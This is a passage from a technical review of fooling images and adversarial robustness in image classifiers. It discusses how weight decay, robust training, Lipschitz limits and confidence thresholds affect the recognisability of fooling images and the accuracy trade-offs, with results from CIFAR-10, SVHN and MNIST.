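The images were unrecognisable and almost empty, with less than 4% of their pixels changed. Among the original networks, the search succeeded for every class on ViT-B/16, with a mean confidence of 99.4%. Mean confidence was lower for AlexNet (75%) and ResNet-50 (80%), so some classes were harder to target.

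Gupta and colleagues also repeated the evolutionary searches from 2014. With the original settings, AlexNet's median confidence on static was only 25.9%, close to the 21.6% that Nguyen and colleagues had found. With about six times as many queries per class, it rose to 99.9%. AlexNet had therefore seemed resistant to static because the search was short. A short search could also explain the 35–52% confidence that Galloway and colleagues measured after 100 steps on MNIST, although their search used gradients, which make each step more effective.

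All three network designs date from 2020 or earlier, so the study does not cover the newest classifiers. It also does not vary the weight penalty. But it shows that high accuracy on ImageNet and a transformer design do not protect a classifier against fooling images.

Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that retraining offers no meaningful protection is too broad. They retrained only the last layer, so the features entering it stayed the same. For patterns on AlexNet, this lowered median confidence from 90.8% to 84.0%, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained all the layers and seen it fall from 88.1% to 11.7%. Even last-layer retraining worked in one case, lowering ResNet-50's median confidence on static from 79.5% to 2.6%. But sparse images still fooled the same retrained network with a median confidence of 99.72%.

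## Why inputs that fool a regularised model can look like real class members

Each step in the search for a fooling image adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image. Whether the result looks like a digit or like static therefore depends on what the gradient looks like when displayed as an image.

### What the search adds in a linear classifier

The gradient of a linear classifier's score, w·x + b, with respect to the input is always w, so each step of gradient ascent on an image adds a multiple of w. Under a strong L2 penalty, w points roughly from one class average to the other. If the classifier gives threes higher scores than sevens, w is roughly proportional to the average three minus the average seven, which is bright where usually only threes have ink and dark where usually only sevens do. Adding enough of w to an image of a seven therefore fades the seven's strokes and adds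 those of a three.

A strongly tilted boundary spoils this effect, because each step then adds mostly patterns in which real digits hardly vary.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, note that an L2 penalty makes a linear model's weights a weighted sum of its training images. The search can then add only patterns found in some combination of those images. These patterns can still be noise, because large positive and negative coefficients can cancel the digits and leave their small irregularities. A stronger penalty leaves less of this noise. With squared error, a penalty of λ‖w‖² multiplies the weight along each independent direction of variation by v/(v + λ), where v is the variance in that direction. At λ = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with variance 0.001 keeps only 1%.

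*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* found that the change that fools a classifier of threes and sevens is hard to recognise. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway and colleagues attribute this partly to the attack, which used only the sign of each weight. Pixels near the border have weights close to zero, but taking the sign gives each of them a full-sized change, which surrounds the digit with noise. Galloway's team attacked their own penalised classifier using the gradient itself, with the same limit on the change to each pixel. The error rate was almost the same (58.9% against 59.1%), and the average distortion was lower (4.00% against 4.57%). The average three was clearly visible in altered sevens, and the average seven in altered threes.

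### Smoother filters in deep networks

In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image, but it is always a weighted sum of the first layer's filters, placed at the positions where they respond. Each step therefore adds whatever pattern the filters contain, such as smooth edges or a fine, irregular texture.

Galloway and colleagues compared the filters of two CIFAR-10 networks that started from the same random weights. The filters were highly textured in the network trained without weight decay and smoother in the one trained with it, where some unnecessary filters became exactly zero. In Tanay and Griffin's LeNet, too, the changes that fooled the network made more sense to people when the filters were smoother.

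Removing filters is not enough to make fooling images look like real class members. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway and colleagues describe the MNIST network from Madry and colleagues, whose fooling images were close to noise. Adversarial training had reduced all but three of its 32 first-layer filters to about zero. Each of the remaining three had a single non-zero weight, and copies of a single pixel can add up to any image, including noise.

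The CIFAR-10 network in the same paper kept about 18 filters, including one for each primary colour and several edge detectors. Applying 18 filters at 256 positions gives 4,608 responses, more than the 3,072 numbers in the picture, so in principle even so few filters could build almost any image. Their smoothness probably matters more than their number, because smooth filters contribute little to pixel-by-pixel noise.

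### House numbers with and without weight decay

*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* tests the effect of weight decay alone. Galloway and colleagues trained two copies of a four-layer network with about 181,000 weights on greyscale house numbers from SVHN, one with weight decay (λ = 0.01) and one without. On 1,000 random test images, the network with weight decay was 90% accurate and the one without was 94% accurate.

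They then used each network to make a fooling image for every digit. The search started from noise with a tenth of the training images' contrast and followed the gradient itself, not its sign, until the network was fully confident. The penalised network's images showed recognisable digits with pronounced edges. The other network's images remained noisy, with only some of the digits faintly visible. The networks differed in the same way when the starting noise was ten times weaker.

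Galloway and colleagues also tested each network on the other's images. The unpenalised network classified the penalised network's digits with full confidence, but the penalised network classified the unpenalised network's noisy patterns with a mean margin of only 28%. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, so probabilities of 0.50 for one digit and 0.22 for the next would give a margin of 28%.

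These two networks had no adversarial training and differed only in the penalty, unlike the CIFAR-10 networks with recognisable fooling images. The experiment is therefore better evidence that weight decay itself makes fooling images recognisable, at least for photographs of digits. But the search still drove the penalised network to full confidence, whereas the MNIST network with λ = 0.5 had reached only 35–52% after 100 steps.

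The 28% margin is harder to interpret. Fooling images often work less well on networks other than the one used to make them, and the experiment had no second unpenalised network on which to measure the usual drop. Galloway and colleagues also don't give the penalised network's mean margin on real house numbers, which may be well below 100%.

### Perfect information at zero accuracy

Galloway and colleagues argue that a sufficiently altered image is no longer a mistake. They base this on a measure of how much a network's prediction T reveals about the original label Y:

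I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the prediction, and H(Y|T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. If all ten digits were equally common, H(Y) would be 3.32. In SVHN some digits are more common than others, so H(Y) is 3.2.

Suppose an attack makes a network label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0. Accuracy is zero, but the prediction determines the original label exactly, so it carries the maximum information about that label. Random guessing would be 10% accurate and give no information.

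They ran this cyclic attack on both house-number networks with increasing strength. The information first fell, by about 0.50 bits from about 2.50 for the network with weight decay and by about 0.75 bits from about 2.75 for the one without. It then rose towards the maximum of 3.2 bits. Both changes were more gradual with weight decay. In another version, the attack pushed each image towards every wrong digit in turn. The information then fell to zero before settling at about 0.2 bits, because the predicted digit could be ruled out as the original.

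According to Galloway and colleagues, an altered input starts to resemble its target class more than its original class at the lowest point of the cyclic curve. They say that further changes make it a legitimate member of the target class, and the network's prediction is then correct.

The information measure only compares predictions with labels, so it can't establish whether the altered images look like their new classes. In the earlier example of a linear classifier tilted by 85 degrees, each class average lies only 0.09 from the boundary. If the examples lie close to their averages, a small change moves all of them across it. Accuracy then falls to zero and the information is a full bit, the maximum for two equally common classes, although the examples have hardly changed. High information shows that the new predictions follow a consistent pattern, but people have to judge whether those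 predictions fit the images.

### When the original label is out of date

Benchmarks usually score an attacked image against its original label, on the assumption that the change is too small to alter what the image shows. If people relabel the image, there are four main possible outcomes.

| What people see after the change | The model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The original class | A new class | The model is wrong |
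| A new class | The same new class | The original label is out of date |
| A new class | The original class | The model is wrong, but the benchmark counts it as right |
| No clear class | Any class | No answer is right, so confidence should be low |

SVHN images of house numbers often include neighbouring digits, and the label refers to the one in the centre, so a shift of a few pixels can change the correct label. Galloway and colleagues also bent images smoothly until the penalised network's answer changed, which worked every time. In an arbitrary sample of ten of these images, some of the new answers had low confidence, and the others usually fitted the bent digit, such as an 8 that had become a 6. Galloway and colleagues judged these images themselves.

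In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked how many of the attacked images that fooled an adversarially trained WideResNet still looked like their original class. The network was 73.71% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 levels, the usual limit for that dataset. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

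By this rule, 727 of the images, or 28%, no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same new class as the network, so about 280 of the network's apparent errors, or 11%, came from outdated labels. The rest of the 727 showed no clear class. The network was wrong about the other 1,902 images, or 72%. Leaving out the invalid images raised its accuracy to 79.49%. The panel was very small, but the result suggests that even against a robust network, most successful attacks within this limit expose real errors.

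Larger changes to an image more often alter what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed altered photographs to online participants for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The largest changes averaged about 20 levels out of 255 per colour value. Changes of this size hardly shifted people's answers when guided by a standard ResNet-50, but when guided by an adversarially trained network, they led to answers that didn't match the original category about 90% of the time. When the changes were instead aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

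The change to an input typically had to be about twice as large for people's answers to shift as often as those of a similar robust network. When the change is between these two sizes, the network often switches its answer while people keep theirs, and the network is then wrong.

Gaziv and colleagues also started from noise, and people chose the intended category 70% of the time, although for some categories the images were often unconvincing. This kind of test overstates how realistic an image looks, because someone choosing among nine animals can get the right one from a hint of a shell or a wing. The SVHN experiment is even weaker evidence because it used ten images per network at each noise level and had no human test.

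A robust model can also be wrong because it keeps the original label after a change has turned the input into a different class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an attack that alters a digit so that people read it as a different one, while trying to keep the model's answer the same. For 48 of 100 altered digits, at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label. On digits like these, more robust models matched people's labels less often. A model that gives the same answer under every change within a fixed limit will also do so when one of those changes turns one digit into another.

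Other attacks leave the original label clearly correct. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric patterns that had fooled image networks. They averaged above 93% accuracy at every difficulty level, so a network that changes its answer on such images is usually wrong.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

A network has perceptually aligned gradients when its gradients show features that people recognise. Srinivas and colleagues explain these gradients using the data manifold, a surface within the space of all possible inputs. Natural images lie on or near this surface. A small change to a photograph has an on-manifold part, which leads to other plausible images, and an off-manifold part, which leads away from them.

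Let g be the gradient of one of the network's outputs, and g_off its off-manifold part. If small random noise has variance σ² in every direction, the expected squared change in the output is approximately σ²‖g‖², of which the off-manifold noise accounts for σ²‖g_off‖². The off-manifold share of the response is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²,

which is also the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. If the on-manifold part has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 1, the share is 10%. A network that hardly responds to implausible changes must therefore have a gradient that points almost entirely towards plausible ones.

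Regularisation can leave a model's input gradient g mostly along the data manifold, even if it penalises all directions equally. A gradient penalty adds λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖² to the loss, where g_on and g_off are the parts of g along and off the manifold. Only shrinking the on-manifold part makes the training images harder to classify, so the off-manifold part tends to shrink first. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector w, so this penalty is the same as weight decay. In a deep network, weight decay limits the gradients only indirectly.

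Srinivas and colleagues also show that the gradients of the best possible classifier contain only features that help tell the classes apart. For cats and dogs, these features would come from the animal and not the background. To test whether robust networks behave similarly, they added a distracting letter A to images of handwritten digits. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust ResNet-18. This fits the SVHN fooling images, which emphasised the edges of the digits.

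In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of gradient penalty, adversarial training or randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of an image. They compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The diffusion model's gradients estimate which pixel changes would make an image more probable.

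With little regularisation, networks responded more to random off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As regularisation increased, the off-manifold response fell while the on-manifold response stayed roughly constant, and the networks' gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's. Beyond a certain strength, the on-manifold response also fell, along with accuracy and the similarity between the gradients. All three methods showed this pattern.

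These results support the explanation for robust networks in general. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rigorously proved that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the best possible classifier. They also didn't vary weight decay in deep networks, so the evidence for including it in the theory comes from the linear case and from small experiments such as the one with house numbers.

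### What human tests found in 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that robust networks tend to produce more recognisable images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search for images that look different but hardly change a network's response. People classified the images found for a robust ResNet-50 better than those found for a standard one.

A network can still draw its class boundaries in different places from people even when its images are recognisable. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each led two of the classifiers to choose different classes, then asked sixty people to choose between those two classes. Each classifier's answers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures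 designed to involve it, while the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture, so anyone who disagreed with one agreed with the other. The average over the four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%. The individual figures near 50% show only that none of the four matched people's answers much more often than the rest.

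A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be unusually difficult, but the gap still shows that robust networks rely partly on different features from people.

Reznik and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that changed pixels directly, without an image generator. When the changes were meant to make two robust networks classify an image differently, people often could not recognise the result. Robust training therefore makes recognisable images more likely but does not guarantee them.

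### Reading a classifier as a density model

A more ambitious explanation holds that a classifier already contains a model of how probable each image is. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, set out the formulas. If f_y(x) is the logit of class y for image x, the joint probability density of the image and the class is

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z,

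where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the usual softmax probabilities. The sum itself gives the density of the image:

p(x) = Σ exp(f_y(x)) / Z.

On this reading, a search that raises the logit for "three" moves towards images that are more probable as threes, which would explain why the resulting images look like threes.

However, ordinary training doesn't determine this density, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 100 from all of an image's logits divides its implied density by e^100, about 10^43, without changing its class probabilities. Adding the same function of the image to every logit can therefore change p(x) in any way while leaving the loss and accuracy unchanged.

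*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration that the gradients of standard classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting loss or accuracy. It therefore favours robust classifiers for guiding image generators, since the attacks used in adversarial training depend on the gradients. This is a good reason to trust the gradients of a robust classifier's probabilities, but not to read a density p(x) from its logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even for attacked images, so adversarial training doesn't determine p(x) either. Weight decay restricts the added function, but it favours functions that need small weights rather than functions that match the density of real images.

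A network can learn the density of its inputs, p(x), if training includes it as a goal. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions of a WideResNet, from one that learned only to classify to one that learned only p(x). They compared the networks with people on six kinds of task, including judging the similarity of image patches and reproducing people's uncertainty about CIFAR-10 labels. In every case, a mixture of the two goals matched people best, often with about equal weight on each. If classification alone produced a good density model, we would expect training on p(x) as well to help less. This evidence is indirect, though, because similarity to human judgements does not measure how accurate a density is.

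As in the earlier example of cats and dogs, even a perfect classifier can be almost certain about an improbable image, so a search for high confidence may go past typical members of the class. Suppose a single number x measures how much an image looks like a three. Sevens are normally distributed around −1 and threes around 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and they are equally common. The correct probability of "three" is 0.9997 at x = 1 and even closer to 1 at x = 3. An image at x = 3 exaggerates all the features of a three, so it may be easy to recognise, but its density among threes is only about 1/3,000 of the density at x = 1.

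The SVHN fooling images may be similar exaggerations. The penalised network classified them with full confidence, so no real house number could score higher, even if street photographs rarely have such pronounced edges.

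## What tighter confident regions cost in accuracy

The penalised house-number network produced more recognisable fooling images than the unpenalised copy, but was 4 percentage points less accurate on real photographs. Accuracy doesn't always fall, though. Tanay and Griffin's strongly penalised LeNet made fewer errors than the weakly penalised one, and Hein and colleagues lowered confidence around noise without losing accuracy. The effect on accuracy depends on how closely the confident region follows the known examples and on the method used to tighten it.

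### Missed members and admitted strangers

A confident region that fits tightly around the training examples leaves out unusual-looking members of the class, such as a cat photographed from above. A looser region includes more of them, but also more inputs that belong to none of the classes.

Suppose an animal classifier receives 1,000 photographs of animals it was trained to recognise and 200 photographs of other things. It gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold.

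| Threshold | Members accepted | Members missed | Strangers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 970 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 850 | 150 | 12 |

Raising the threshold keeps out 48 more strangers but misses 120 more members. This is worthwhile only if admitting a stranger does more than 2.5 times as much harm as missing a member. If there were 2,000 strangers instead of 200, the higher threshold would keep out 480 more of them, and the break-even ratio would fall to 0.25. The best threshold therefore depends on how common strangers are, which can't be determined from the training set.

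Recall is the share of members that the classifier accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are members. In the example, the higher threshold lowers recall from 97% to 85% and raises precision from 94.2% to 98.6%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses these terms to compare linear units with radial basis function (RBF) units. A linear unit responds to every input that lies far enough in one direction, so its recall is high but its precision can be low. An RBF unit responds only near one point, which gives it high precision and low recall.

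### RBF networks are unsure when wrong

The simplest RBF networks compute a separate probability for each class instead of using a softmax. Each probability falls towards zero as the input gets farther from the centre of that class, so all the probabilities can be close to zero at once.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares such a network with two others on MNIST digits. One of the others is a maxout network, a deep network whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. The attack changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

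| Classifier | Error under attack | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network's mean confidence on ordinary digits was 60.6%. Rejecting predictions below a threshold between that figure and its mean confidence on mistakes under attack would probably remove most of those mistakes. On plain noise, the network never gave a class a probability above 0.5, whereas a softmax classifier did so for 59.8% of samples.

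RBF units generalise poorly, because a digit that has moved or changed shape can lie far from the stored centre. The researchers also tried deeper networks with RBF and similar units, but every version that resisted attack had a high error even on its training images. The researchers suggest that better training methods might one day fix this, so the failure doesn't prove that a cautious network must be inaccurate.

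### The price on threes and sevens

In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway and colleagues measured how a strong L2 penalty affected the accuracy of a linear classifier that distinguishes threes from sevens. They started its weights at the average three minus the average seven, then trained it for 10,000 updates with a penalty of 0.05. The attack again changed each pixel by up to 0.25. Error under attack was 59%, down from 99% for the earlier logistic regression, but error on unaltered images rose from 1.6% to 4%.

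The starting weights account for nearly all of this improvement, since they lowered the error under attack by 39 points before any training. But a strong penalty produced a similar result with random starting weights.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier logistic regression | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 penalty of 0.05, starting from the class averages | 4% | 59% |
| L2 penalty of 3.25, random start | about 4% | 64% |
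| L1 penalty of 3.25, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | 29% |

The adversarially trained classifier looks best in this table, but setting a few well-chosen pixels to full brightness reduced its accuracy to chance. The classifier with the L2 penalty of 0.05 was reasonably robust to both attacks. A single attack is therefore not enough to compare methods with the same ordinary error.

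Galloway and colleagues think it is worth losing 2.4 points of ordinary accuracy to gain 40 points under attack. Whether the penalised classifier makes fewer errors overall depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of the inputs is attacked, the total error is 1.6 + 97.4q per cent for the earlier classifier and 4 + 55q per cent for the penalised one, so the penalised classifier makes fewer errors only if q is above about 5.7 per cent. The attack can leave digits ambiguous to people, so some of the penalised classifier's 59 per cent error on attacked inputs may not be real mistakes.

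### A higher price on CIFAR-10

The loss of accuracy was much larger for colour photographs. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, Galloway and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with both a strong penalty and adversarial training. It was 56% accurate on ordinary test images, 31.7 points below the adversarially trained WideResNet from Madry and colleagues.

When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the small network kept 72% of its accuracy and the WideResNet kept about 52%. The WideResNet was still more accurate under attack, at 45.8% against about 40%. The share of accuracy kept is a misleading measure, because a classifier that always answers "cat" keeps all of its 10% accuracy. The better argument for the small network is that its accuracy under attack was within 6 points of the WideResNet's, although it has only 1.5% as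 many weights.

A low-capacity network can also do better than a larger one on images with non-adversarial damage. In the follow-up, Galloway and colleagues swapped colour values at random positions within each picture. People could still make out the pictures with 26% of the values swapped. At that level, a small network with weight decay (λ = 0.001) and adversarial training was 63.1% accurate, compared with 31.7% for the adversarially trained WideResNet and 15.4% for an ordinary WideResNet.

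Weight decay itself made a smaller difference. It usually raised the small network's accuracy by 3 to 6 points against repeated gradient steps with a limit below 16 levels. With larger changes, the network without weight decay did better, but accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

Galloway and colleagues trained a WideResNet with 10 to 100 times its normal weight decay, and it did not pass 30% accuracy. They kept every other training setting the same, though a smaller step size might have given a better result. Their experiment therefore measures the accuracy lost by raising weight decay alone, and large networks might lose far less if other settings were adjusted too.

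### Which costs are unavoidable

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If a familiar and an unfamiliar source can produce the same image, no classifier can accept it from one and refuse it from the other. If an example of one class lies less than 2ε from an example of another, no classifier can label both correctly and keep both labels fixed under every change of length up to ε. If the classes are further apart, a classifier with its boundary halfway between them can do both.

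*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are separable. This suggests that robust networks lose accuracy on these datasets mostly because a good boundary is hard to learn from limited examples. However, the evidence covers only the collected images, and other images from different classes could lie closer together.

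Other experiments improved ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack at once, which would be impossible if the original networks were already at the limit of a trade-off between the two. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training lowered a large maxout network's ordinary error on MNIST from 1.14% to 0.78%. Error under attack fell from 89.4% for an ordinary maxout network to 17.9%. The trained network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so a confidence threshold would have missed many of them.

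Rounding the weights can help too. Galloway and colleagues compared two penalised classifiers that tell threes from sevens. The one with ordinary 32-bit weights was 95.0% accurate on unaltered digits and 81.1% accurate under an attack of 0.1 per pixel. With 8-bit weights, these figures were 95.8% and 84.8%.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A Lipschitz-constrained network has a fixed limit, L, on how fast its output can change:

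‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Suppose a two-class network has L = 1 and the sign of its score gives the label. An input with a score of 0.8 then keeps its label under every change shorter than 0.8. This proof, called a certificate, doesn't depend on any particular attack.

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant L to 1 doesn't restrict the shape of its decision boundary, although many researchers assumed that the limit must reduce accuracy. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing any network's output by its own Lipschitz constant gives a network with L = 1 and exactly the same labels. To demonstrate that the boundary is unrestricted, they trained a network with L = 1 to fit random labels for CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy.

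The loss causes the trade-off. For a label y of +1 or −1, they use

ln(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))),

where τ is the loss temperature. It multiplies the score, unlike the softmax temperature, which divides the logits. Because the limit on f stops the network from enlarging its own scores, τ plays the part that the norm ‖w‖ played in the linear classifier. A small τ makes training maximise the average of y·f(x), and a large τ makes it concentrate on the examples that the network gets wrong.

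A low τ can reduce accuracy. In a small example, each class consisted of one cluster with 90% of its members and another with 10%. At low τ, the network treated the small cluster as noise, even though its points were genuine but unusual members of the class. It fitted both clusters when τ was high. In an extreme case, the classifier with the best average certificate can be wrong almost half the time even though the two classes don't overlap.

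A small convolutional network with L = 1 reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 when τ was tuned for accuracy. Béthune and colleagues therefore attribute much of the poor accuracy that others had reported to the usual setting, τ = 1. *LipSSD* (2026) applies τ to the classification part of a network that locates and labels objects. There too, τ trades accuracy against robustness, with higher values favouring accuracy.

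In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and varied L instead of τ, which has the same effect. In the table, attacks could change an image by a total length of 0.5, and certified accuracy is the share of images provably safe from changes of length 0.14.

| Limit L | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
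| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% | 0.230, underconfident |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% | 0.135, underconfident |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 0.032, underconfident |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% | 0.016, overconfident |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% | 0.055, overconfident |

Between L = 4 and L = 128, each gain in accuracy comes with a loss of robustness. But at L = 1, the tightest limit, the network is worse than at L = 4 in every column. The trade-off also depends on the method. An adversarially trained network without a Lipschitz limit was 87.0% accurate and 61.9% accurate under attack, better on both measures than the network with L = 32, although its robustness was not certified.

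### Adjusting the penalty during training

A fixed λ can reduce accuracy further, because the gradient from the data changes during training while λ stays the same. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, studied this in adversarially trained networks. With a small λ, accuracy on attacked held-out images stopped improving and then declined late in training. A large λ prevented the decline, but the network fitted the training data less well and ended up less robust.

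Their method keeps the pull of the penalty in a constant ratio to the pull of the data. At each update it sets

λ = r × ‖gradient of the loss‖ / ‖w‖,

where r is a constant that the user chooses, and then smooths the result over recent updates. With r = 0.022, a gradient of length 2 and weights of length 40, λ is 0.0011. If the gradient shrinks to 0.2, λ falls to 0.00011.

The table compares the best fixed λ with the best r. Attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels.

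| Data | Accuracy, fixed / adaptive | Accuracy under attack, fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% / 87.1% | 45.2% / 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% / 61.4% | 22.5% / 27.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.9% / 48.5% | 16.7% / 19.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.0% / 93.0% | 44.2% / 47.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 84.0% / 85.4% | 78.7% / 79.2% |
| Flowers | 91.0% / 90.4% | 32.4% / 39.2% |

The adaptive networks did better than the fixed-penalty networks on both kinds of accuracy on five of the six datasets, even though the researchers tried up to twice as many values for the fixed penalty. On four datasets, the adaptive networks also had a lower total of loss and fixed penalty than the networks trained to minimise that total, so training with a fixed λ had missed better solutions to that minimisation problem.

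The best fixed values were mostly close to the usual range, at 0.00089 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0005 for CIFAR-100. The experiment doesn't test whether penalties a hundred times stronger would become usable with the adaptive method, and it doesn't measure confidence on unfamiliar images.

### What the best robust models achieve

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists a WideResNet from Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.71% under attack. A modified version scores 75.28% on the ranking's standard set of attacks, but another attack lowers its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the ranking's leading model has 75.22% ordinary accuracy and 42.66% under attack. Images in both datasets are the same size and attacks on them have the same limit of 8 levels, so robustness appears to reduce accuracy more when a network has to distinguish more classes.

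On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet from Madry and colleagues had about 88% ordinary accuracy and 46% under attack in 2018. Both figures have since risen a lot, even though the limit on the attacks is the same and the tests are harder, so much of the accuracy loss in 2018 was not intrinsic. But the improvement required a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. For an 18-layer network, *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 81.1% ordinary accuracy and 50.1% under attack for a well-known method from 2020.

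*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 robust models on ordinary inputs with that of standard models, which are trained without adversarial examples. One comparison used standard models with the same or a similar network design, and the other used the best standard model of any design.

| Data and limit on changes | All robust models, against a similar design | Ten most robust, against the best ordinary model |
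|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per colour value | −7.6 points | −5.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length of 0.5 | −3.5 points | −5.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | −17.5 points | −21.2 points |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | −8.5 points | −13.1 points |

Comparing robust models with ordinary models of similar design gives the better estimate of how much accuracy robustness loses, because the best ordinary models also differ in design. The estimate is still rough, since about half of the matches used a related design instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points. Some robust models also had extra training images, which may hide part of the accuracy loss.

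These benchmarks measure whether a classifier still labels a real image correctly after a slight change. They contain no unfamiliar inputs, so a high rank doesn't mean a model will reject them.

### Refusing to answer or retraining

Setting a confidence threshold has much smaller drawbacks than retraining with a stronger penalty. A threshold leaves the classifier's labels unchanged, the operator can adjust it at any time, and a person can examine the inputs that fall below it. After retraining, the classifier mislabels some class members that it used to label correctly, whereas a threshold would at worst leave them unlabelled. The unpenalised house-number network made about 60 mistakes per 1,000 images and the penalised one about 100. If the operator set aside the unpenalised network's 40 least confident images for a person to examine, the network would make at most about 60 mistakes on the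 rest.

Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold works only if the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs and mistakes than on familiar inputs it classifies correctly. The maxout network was 97.6% confident on average when an attack fooled it, so a threshold high enough to reject most of these mistakes would also reject many real digits. Retraining can change which inputs get high confidence, making a threshold more or less effective.

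Rescaling the logits of a finished network has the same limitation as a threshold. Chiron and colleagues show this for certified robustness. The change that a network can provably withstand is

(correct logit − highest other logit) / (√2 × L).

Multiplying all the logits by c multiplies both the lead and L by c, so the result stays the same. Multiplying the logits of a finished network with L = 1 by about 1.85 calibrated it but left its accuracy at 63.1%. Among the limits tried in training, L = 32 gave the best calibration, with 86.7% accuracy.

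A threshold can also be combined with a Lipschitz limit. Béthune and colleagues describe a two-class network with L = 1 that answers only if its score is at least m or at most −m. An attacker must change an accepted input by at least m to alter its label, and by at least 2m to get the opposite answer accepted. This rule rejects inputs near the boundary, but the score can keep growing with distance from it, so the network may still accept an unfamiliar input far from all the data.

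Trying different confidence thresholds on the existing network therefore makes sense before retraining it. Retraining with a stronger penalty is worth testing if every threshold either accepts too many unfamiliar inputs or rejects too many that belong to a known class.

### Choosing λ when both errors matter

Theory offers little help in choosing λ. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain that classical learning theory supports trading some fit to the data for a simpler class of models. But its guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data, which excludes strangers. They also argue that no theorem connects the small norm of an individual model with good performance on new data. The choice of λ therefore has to rest on measurements:

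1. Estimate how common strangers will be, and how much harm each kind of error does.
2. Train networks with several values of λ, starting from the usual one and increasing it by a factor of about three each time. Adjust the step size for each value, so that a failure of training doesn't look like a cost of the penalty.
3. For each network, find the threshold with the lowest total harm on held-out members and strangers. A common threshold would be unfair, because a penalty lowers confidence on members too.
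4. Choose the λ with the lowest total, then check it on strangers from a source that played no part in the choice, and on fooling images from a long search.

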